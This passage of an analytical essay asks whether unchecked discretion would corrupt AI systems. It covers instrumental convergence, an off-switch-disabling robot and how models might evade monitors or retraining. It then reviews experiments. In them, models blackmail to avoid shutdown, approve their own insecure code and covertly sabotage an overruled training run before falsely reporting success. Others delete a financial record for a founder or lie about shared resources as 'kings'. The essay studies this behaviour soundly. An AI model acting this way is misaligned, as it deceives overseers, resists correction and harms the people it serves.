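Even when p is zero, an agent will abuse its discretion only if b is greater than m. Removing the audits changes the behaviour of the tempted manager and of the agent with no scruples, but the agent that gains nothing still has no reason to pad a claim, because discretion alone doesn't create a motive. The question for AI is therefore whether anything would make b positive, and how large m would be.

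### What could give an AI system a motive?

One possible source of corruption is a badly chosen training objective. Suppose a company trains an AI system to handle expense claims and rewards it for keeping successful appeals rare. If the system also controls the appeals process, it can raise its score by making appeals hard to submit, which gives it an incentive to cheat staff even though nobody intended to create one.

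Pinker expects engineers to build safeguards into AI, as they do with table saws and cars, and to correct faults at every stage. He finds it bizarre to think they would leave safeguards out. This is a good answer for faults that people notice, such as a table saw that cuts off a finger, but an employee who gives up on an appeal looks the same in the statistics as one who never had a complaint. Pinker also assumed that AI would progress slowly enough to leave plenty of time for corrections, but since 2015 it has progressed much faster than he expected.

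A stronger objection is that rewarding a behaviour does not necessarily make a system want the reward. Training might only give it a habit of rejecting appeals. That habit would harm the staff, but the system would be faulty rather than corrupt, because it would only repeat the abuses it had practised, whereas a corrupt official looks for new ways to cheat people.

Training on human writing could also make an agent corruptible by power. Yudkowsky's comparison with bleeding transistors suits a mind whose designers write its goals from scratch, but language models first learn from enormous amounts of text by people who, if he is right, have this tendency. The models could learn to imitate it without the biology behind it.

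But the same text also contains many condemnations of corruption, including Acton's, so a model could learn scruples along with temptations, and developers then train it further to behave well. Imitating a greedy character also isn't the same as being greedy. If Yudkowsky's theory is correct, text may convey one half of the adaptation better than the other. It records the revolutionary's sincere speeches but less of his later pleasure in power, which is mostly bodily. A model might therefore learn a motive for seizing power, that good people should take control from bad rulers, without learning to want rewards such as food and mates.

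The third possible source would apply even to a system with no human habits. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it instrumental convergence. Power is useful for goals as different as making paperclips and curing diseases, so an agent could want it without enjoying it.

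The French site Parlons Futur reproduces a debate on this question in which Russell considers a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If somebody might switch the robot off first, its best plan includes preventing that. Russell says the robot doesn't need hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct to reach this conclusion, and he calls this a simple mathematical observation.

If there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the robot off, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%. The gain b is only 0.01 of a successful delivery, but that is enough for the robot to disable the switch if p and m are both zero. LeCun replies, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that the robot loses its reason to stay on once the coffee arrives, and that competent designers would add safeguards to its objective. A penalty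 for tampering worth 0.05 of a delivery would be enough to stop the robot in this case. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 10%, the gain would rise to 0.1, and the robot would disable the switch despite the penalty. The penalty has to exceed the largest gain the robot will ever face, which its designers may not be able to predict.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* found the discussion involving LeCun and Russell confused and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. Russell's conclusion is hard to avoid if an agent calculates the best plan for a single goal, but real systems may plan only a few steps ahead or follow habits. Power helps with most imaginable goals, but developers do not choose goals at random, and they may choose limited ones for which extra power is of little use. Power to get things done is also different from power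 over other people, and an agent that needs resources may find it easier to ask for them.

These arguments give reasons why b could be positive, but they don't show how large it would be or that m would be smaller.

### What would the usual restraints need?

People who expect to answer for their decisions may behave better because they fear a penalty, think more carefully or care about their reputation. Each of these reasons would apply to an AI system only under certain conditions.

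For a penalty to deter a system, the system must expect it and must be worse off by the standard of its own goals when it happens. Officials usually fear losing their jobs, which matters only if they could not earn as much elsewhere. In Aidt's model, where a tax collector who gets caught taking a bribe of b loses his job but pays no fine, he stays honest if his salary exceeds his outside wage by:

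b·(1 − p)/p

If the chance of detection is 10%, deterring a £500 bribe takes a salary premium of £4,500. If the chance is 1%, it takes £49,500, and with no chance of detection no salary is high enough. An AI system draws no salary, but it could lose the opportunity to keep pursuing its goal. That threat would deter only a system whose goal extends beyond its current task. Long-term goals also give a system more reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so the systems that are easiest to threaten may also have the most to gain from escaping control.

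More monitoring may not help either. Aidt reports a theoretical result that hiring more monitors can increase corruption if the monitors are corruptible. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to audit another has a similar problem, because both copies may share faults and overlook the same offences.

Careful thinking can restrain a system only if it considers its reasons before acting, lets them affect what it does, and has values that count against the abuse. If m is zero, thinking longer will only help it find a better way to get b. Asking for a written justification could also backfire if developers reward the system for sounding convincing, because it might learn to write better excuses without changing how it acts.

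A system will care about its reputation only if it values approval or needs it for something else. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which could produce something like a wish for approval. But such training rewards what looks good to the raters, and nobody is rating anything when discretion is unchecked. Reputation could still be more powerful for AI models than for people in one respect, because thousands of offices may use copies of the same model, and a scandal in one could lead all the others to drop it. The model's developer would certainly care about that, but the model would care only if being used mattered to its goals.

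Developers can also retrain or remove the system, and neither remedy needs its cooperation. Groenendijk distinguishes three ways to control an agent: incentives that make some options more or less attractive, directives that forbid some options, and persuasion that changes what the agent wants. Retraining has the same aim as persuasion, but a human official has to listen before persuasion can work. Klitgaard recommends fixing institutions partly because reformers can't "engineer incorruptible officials". AI developers can at least try, by training a system to have a high m, and they can switch it off even if it isn't afraid of being switched off.

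Retraining can correct a system only after somebody discovers the abuse, so a system that nobody can check is as safe from retraining as it is from punishment. Retraining may also stop only the kinds of abuse that the trainers found. And a system that acts to preserve its present goals will have a reason to avoid retraining by hiding what it would otherwise do. In Groenendijk's model, agents similarly spend effort on hiding their actions from the people who monitor them.

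### Could an AI system feel entitled?

Lammers and colleagues attributed powerful people's hypocrisy to a sense of entitlement. Nobody knows whether an AI system can feel anything, but entitlement as defined here is a belief, and a belief can show in what an agent does. If the expense system strictly limited hotel bills but exempted its own spending on computing time, on the grounds that its work mattered more, it would be acting as if it were entitled. It could have learned that reasoning from the many people who have written about why the rules should not apply to them.

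Legitimacy has a clearer counterpart, because developers can tell a system what makes power legitimate. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution suggests judging power by whether someone gained it through a fair process, whether it is subject to meaningful checks and can be contested or undone later, and whether its holder acts openly. These criteria don't depend on whether the holder feels deserving, so Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary could easily fail all of them.

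The constitution also asks Claude to be wary of the ways power can distort judgement, and to cooperate with people who oversee its power and may take it away. That is close to the caution that Yudkowsky recommends to humans and thinks unnecessary for well-designed AIs. Anthropic evidently does not assume its models are immune to such distortion. But the constitution states what the company wants from its models, and training may not achieve it.

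The Dutch students who recalled deserved power were lenient with themselves, while those who recalled undeserved power were strict. If that result is sound and a model has learned the same pattern from human writing, telling the model that its authority is legitimate could make it more self-indulgent. Telling it that its authority is temporary and open to challenge might be safer.

### Which causes would carry over to AI?

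If human corruption comes from the situation, AI systems are not necessarily at risk, and if it comes from an evolved drive, they are not necessarily safe.

A situation can affect people's behavior through motives that only humans have. The Swiss leaders became more selfish when they gained a more profitable option, but a leader who had no use for money would have ignored it. Rus's powerful leaders kept less when they expected an interview, perhaps because admitting how much they had kept would have embarrassed them. An AI system in the same position might want nothing from the fund and feel no embarrassment. To predict that unchecked discretion would corrupt it, we need some reason to think that abuse would serve its goals or fit its learned habits, that its scruples would be too weak to prevent the abuse, and that it could find and use the opportunity.

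The system would also have to take account of checks, because otherwise removing them would not change its behavior. If it never considered the chance of detection, it would cheat just as much in front of an auditor, which would be a serious fault but an easy one to find.

An evolved motive could reach an AI system through imitation, or something similar could arise from a new process of selection. Zador and LeCun point out that AI systems never went through natural selection, but developers keep the versions that score well and discard the rest, and customers decide which ones spread. If systems that make themselves hard to replace tend to stay in use, later systems may resemble them, even if nobody intended it. The analogy to natural selection is loose, since developers can see what they are selecting and change their minds.

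The argument from absent drives has another gap. If evolution gave people ambition, it probably also gave them sympathy, guilt and a dislike of seeming unfair. An agent without evolved drives would lack these too, unless its training supplied them. Having no lust for power may lower b, but it doesn't raise m, and the agent in the table with no scruples pads a claim for £1 as soon as the audits stop. Norwegian diplomats parked legally in New York even when the city couldn't enforce its fines. In an AI system, whatever restrained them would have to come from its designers or from what it had learned.

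## How do AI systems behave when they have discretion and expect no check?

No published experiment appears to have tested this question directly. Such a test would give an AI model control over something others depend on, randomly vary whether anyone could check its decisions, and compare how the model judged its own conduct with how it judged the same conduct in others. Researchers have studied parts of the question separately, mostly in simulations with large language models. These models might behave like corrupt people only because they imitate human writing.

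### Do models go easier on themselves?

Early research used questionnaires to look for hypocrisy in AI systems. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two sets of questions from moral psychology, one about which values matter in general and the other about how to judge particular misdeeds. According to Araujo (2025), a co-author, both models were reasonably consistent within each set, but the values they endorsed contradicted their judgements of the misdeeds.

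This is inconsistency rather than hypocrisy as defined here, because the models' own conduct was not compared with anyone else's. It also doesn't show any effect of power or observation. Imitation could easily explain the inconsistency, since a questionnaire and a story about a misdeed resemble different kinds of human writing, and a model could imitate each without having a settled view. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

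Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared what models do with how they judge a person who does the same. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer:

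P(doctor | surgery) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·n)

p is the initial chance that this person is the doctor, and d and n are the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. Suppose d is 30% and n is 2%. If p is 60% for the man and 40% for the woman, the chance of being the doctor rises to 96% for him if he operated and 91% for her if she did. Being slightly surer about the man is therefore statistically sound.

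In a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, people reasoned this way themselves but called others who did so unintelligent, immoral and sexist. Vitali and Banaji report that the models did the same to a greater extent.

However, the models put n at zero in at least 99% of trials, which makes the answer 100% for both the man and the woman. When Claude estimated d and n first, it gave 100% in all 210 sessions. A model that answers this way and then condemns somebody for being surer about the man is not condemning its own answer. The charge of hypocrisy is more convincing where the models' own answers favoured the man. Even there, imitation is a likely cause, since models learn from both statistics textbooks and criticism of sexist assumptions. The models had no power over anyone, and the experimenters did not vary whether the models expected to be watched.

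Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) report the closest counterpart to H, the gap between ratings of one's own act and someone else's, in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to rate how risky or correct an action was. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own previous message, or the model produced and rated it in a single answer.

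In some tests, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in files to lure models into writing insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve the code. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve such code when it appeared to be their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction, from low risk in a fresh conversation to high risk after the leak, were five to ten times less common.

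The models were most lenient about their own work when it was bad. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working piece of code above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous message and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one answer. The models could therefore recognise many of the faults they missed in their own work. Giving them more room to reason did not consistently help.

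But simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. If the models had believed that they deserved gentler treatment, being told should have mattered more. The bias depended mainly on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Khullar and colleagues compare it to commitment bias, people's tendency to stick with a course because they chose it. Imitation is another possible explanation, because people usually defend what they have just proposed, and a model trained to continue text may do the same.

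These experiments also did not vary power or observation, but they matter for oversight. If a company let an AI system approve an expense claim and then asked it in the same conversation whether the approval was sound, the company would probably get a more lenient answer than if it asked in a new conversation.

### Does suspecting a test change what models do?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in simulated workplaces sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reported that the models behaved more dangerously when they concluded the situation was real than when they took it for a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

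A model that behaves better when it suspects a test resembles an official who behaves better when expecting an audit, but the comparison is imperfect. A model that suspects a test has reason to think both that somebody is watching and that nobody will get hurt. The first belief could make it more careful, while the second could make it more willing to act out a harmful role. Suspicion could therefore make its conduct better or worse, even if models respond to being watched exactly as people do.

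In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found no clear difference in a newer simulation. In the simulation, a model works as a research agent on a fictional project that will change how another model represents its own inner states. The agent has objected that the change would stop the other model from saying it withdraws its consent, but the project lead has overruled the objection and restricted what the agent may post.

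In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would restart it. Instead, it secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the training step had no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

Gemini covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test (58%) and four of the eight in which it did not (50%). With so few runs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from 36 percentage points less sabotage when it voiced suspicion to 53 points more. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, in one run. Many of the others intervened without permission but told the team. However, Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini.

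Even a large difference would be weak evidence that suspicion changes conduct, because nobody assigned the suspicion at random. Imagine 100 runs in which voicing suspicion has no effect, but half the scenarios are crude and half are convincing:

| Scenario | Runs with suspicion voiced | Runs without | Share with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Convincing | 10 | 40 | 60% |

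Sabotage would occur in 14 of the 50 runs with voiced suspicion (28%) and in 26 of the 50 runs without it (52%). Suspicion would seem to cut sabotage nearly in half, even though the scenarios caused the whole difference.

A model may also suspect a test without saying so, or say so only after it has settled on what to do. Lynch and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. They also note that models may act differently when they recognise an evaluation, citing research by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. To measure the effect of observation, experimenters would have to vary the signs of a test at random and separately vary whether the model expects anyone to read its records.

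The project lead's questions revealed what Gemini had done but came too late to prevent it. Warning the agent about the questions in advance, as Rus warned some leaders about an interview, would show whether expecting questions also restrains a model.

Gemini gained no rank or resources from the sabotage. It later wrote that it had put its own assessment of the experiment above its instructions, which makes it more like Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary than a manager padding her expenses. OpenAI agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, which suggests that agents can overreach without wanting status.

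Imitation could explain Gemini's behaviour too, since human writing contains many whistleblowers and rebellious machines. The instructions may also have encouraged the behaviour by describing the agent as the team's technical lead "through competence, not formal appointment". Comparing these instructions with a version that describes the agent as a junior assistant would show whether the agent's authority mattered.

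An AI system can also help a corrupt person without a motive of its own. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was an assistant on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed a line recording a $35,000 transfer to the founder. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. This shows obedience rather than an effect of power, but such an assistant could make it easier for a manager to pad her expenses.

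### What do models do with authority over other agents?

Only a few experiments have given models authority and varied how much they had. The most direct is by Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, in which four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent that took an amount z earned:

payoff = z/3 + R/4

R is what remained in the pool after everyone had taken their share. An agent that took another $3 immediately gained $0.25 and cost each of the other three $0.75. The remainder then doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left.

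In the equal game, the agents chose at the same time and could each take up to $30. In the boss game, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but still had the $30 limit. In the third version, one agent, the king, also chose last but could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king first told the others how large the pool was and could lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each figure.

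| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the pool survived in 90% of the equal games, 47% of the boss games, 23% of the king games and 13% of the games in which the king could lie. The kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. These results are relevant to both discretion and power, because removing the limit gave the king more options and more control over what the others earned. They don't show how observation affects behavior, because no king faced a check that the experimenter could remove.

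The kings were not always to blame for the collapse. When o4-mini played, the other agents took more than a sustainable share in every round of the king game, and the king did so in 90% of rounds. GPT-5's subordinates often reasoned that cooperating was pointless when the king could take everything.

A calculating, selfish king wouldn't take everything at once either, because he earns more by waiting. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and he earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20 that round. He earns $245 if he does this for 11 rounds and takes the whole $75 in the last, but only $25 if he takes it all in the first round, which ends the game.

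GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round. Yet when Borah asked the models to choose between taking the maximum immediately and a sustainable strategy that paid more over several rounds, every model answered at least 92% of the questions correctly. Their failure to apply this in the game looks more like short-sightedness than calculated corruption. GPT-4o and o3 behaved in a more calculated way. In the runs where the pool survived, their kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, much as Brazilian mayors stole more when they had no election to face.

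Borah also compares the models with 19 human kings, who took $18.16 on average in a 2011 experiment. GPT-4o's kings took almost the same amount in the first round, $17.40. But the humans played only once and had no future income to protect, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o and the humans were similarly restrained.

Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D" to test whether the models were playing the part of a greedy king. In the king's role, GPT-4o-mini still took almost everything, and GPT-4o took about 30% of what was left. The titles therefore don't explain how these two models behaved. A model could still have learned from human writing how people act when they choose last and can take what they like.

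In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents act as government bodies under three simplified constitutions, which the researchers called communist, socialist and federal. Another AI model searched the transcripts for corruption. They conclude that the system of government affected corruption more than the choice of model did, except with models that were corrupt under every system.

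For GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the system of government made more difference than which model held office. Averaged over the two models, offences such as bribery and theft appeared in 15% of runs under the socialist system and 51% under the federal one, while GPT-5-mini averaged 49% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 23%. Across all six models, however, which model held office made more difference than the system. Averages ranged from 23% to 100% across the models, compared with 57% to 74% across the three systems.

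The experiment can't isolate the effect of checks, because the systems also differed in their economies and number of agents. The federal system had separate branches, courts and an audit office, yet Claude was corrupt in 60% of runs under it, compared with 10% under the centralised communist system. The federal system also had the most agents, and one corrupt passage was enough to count a run as corrupt. GPT-5-mini showed a broadly similar pattern without the political labels, but a role such as treasury or parliament could still prompt a model to imitate politicians as described in its training data.

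*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a duty to justify decisions. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally. A manager saw each contribution and could punish or reward the agents. In one version, everyone saw the punishments and the manager's reasons. In another, the punished agent learned only that it had lost tokens.

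Agents broke their promises about contributions slightly more often when punishment was anonymous. The rate rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok 3. It stayed at zero for DeepSeek V3 and at about 21% to 22% for Qwen Plus. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increases to weaker accountability, but the agents were observed equally in both versions, since the manager could see every contribution. The measure also covered the whole group's promises rather than managers' use of power. The article lists only eight set-ups for this experiment, too few to run all six models under both of the less open versions it describes.

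Paying the manager had a clearer effect. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen privately offered favours for votes. With a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, while GPT-4o still made no offers. This shows the effect of an incentive to seek power, not of having it. The agents were also told to maximise their own earnings, which gave them a motive that an AI system might otherwise lack. They could also have been imitating vote-buying, which is common in human writing about elections.

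No experiment appears to have varied whether a model believes its authority is legitimate. Seyedin and colleagues compared elected, permanent and rotating managers, but they measured group cooperation rather than whether elected managers felt entitled or treated themselves more leniently. The elections were also a weak check, since groups of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections and mixed groups did so in only four of 48.
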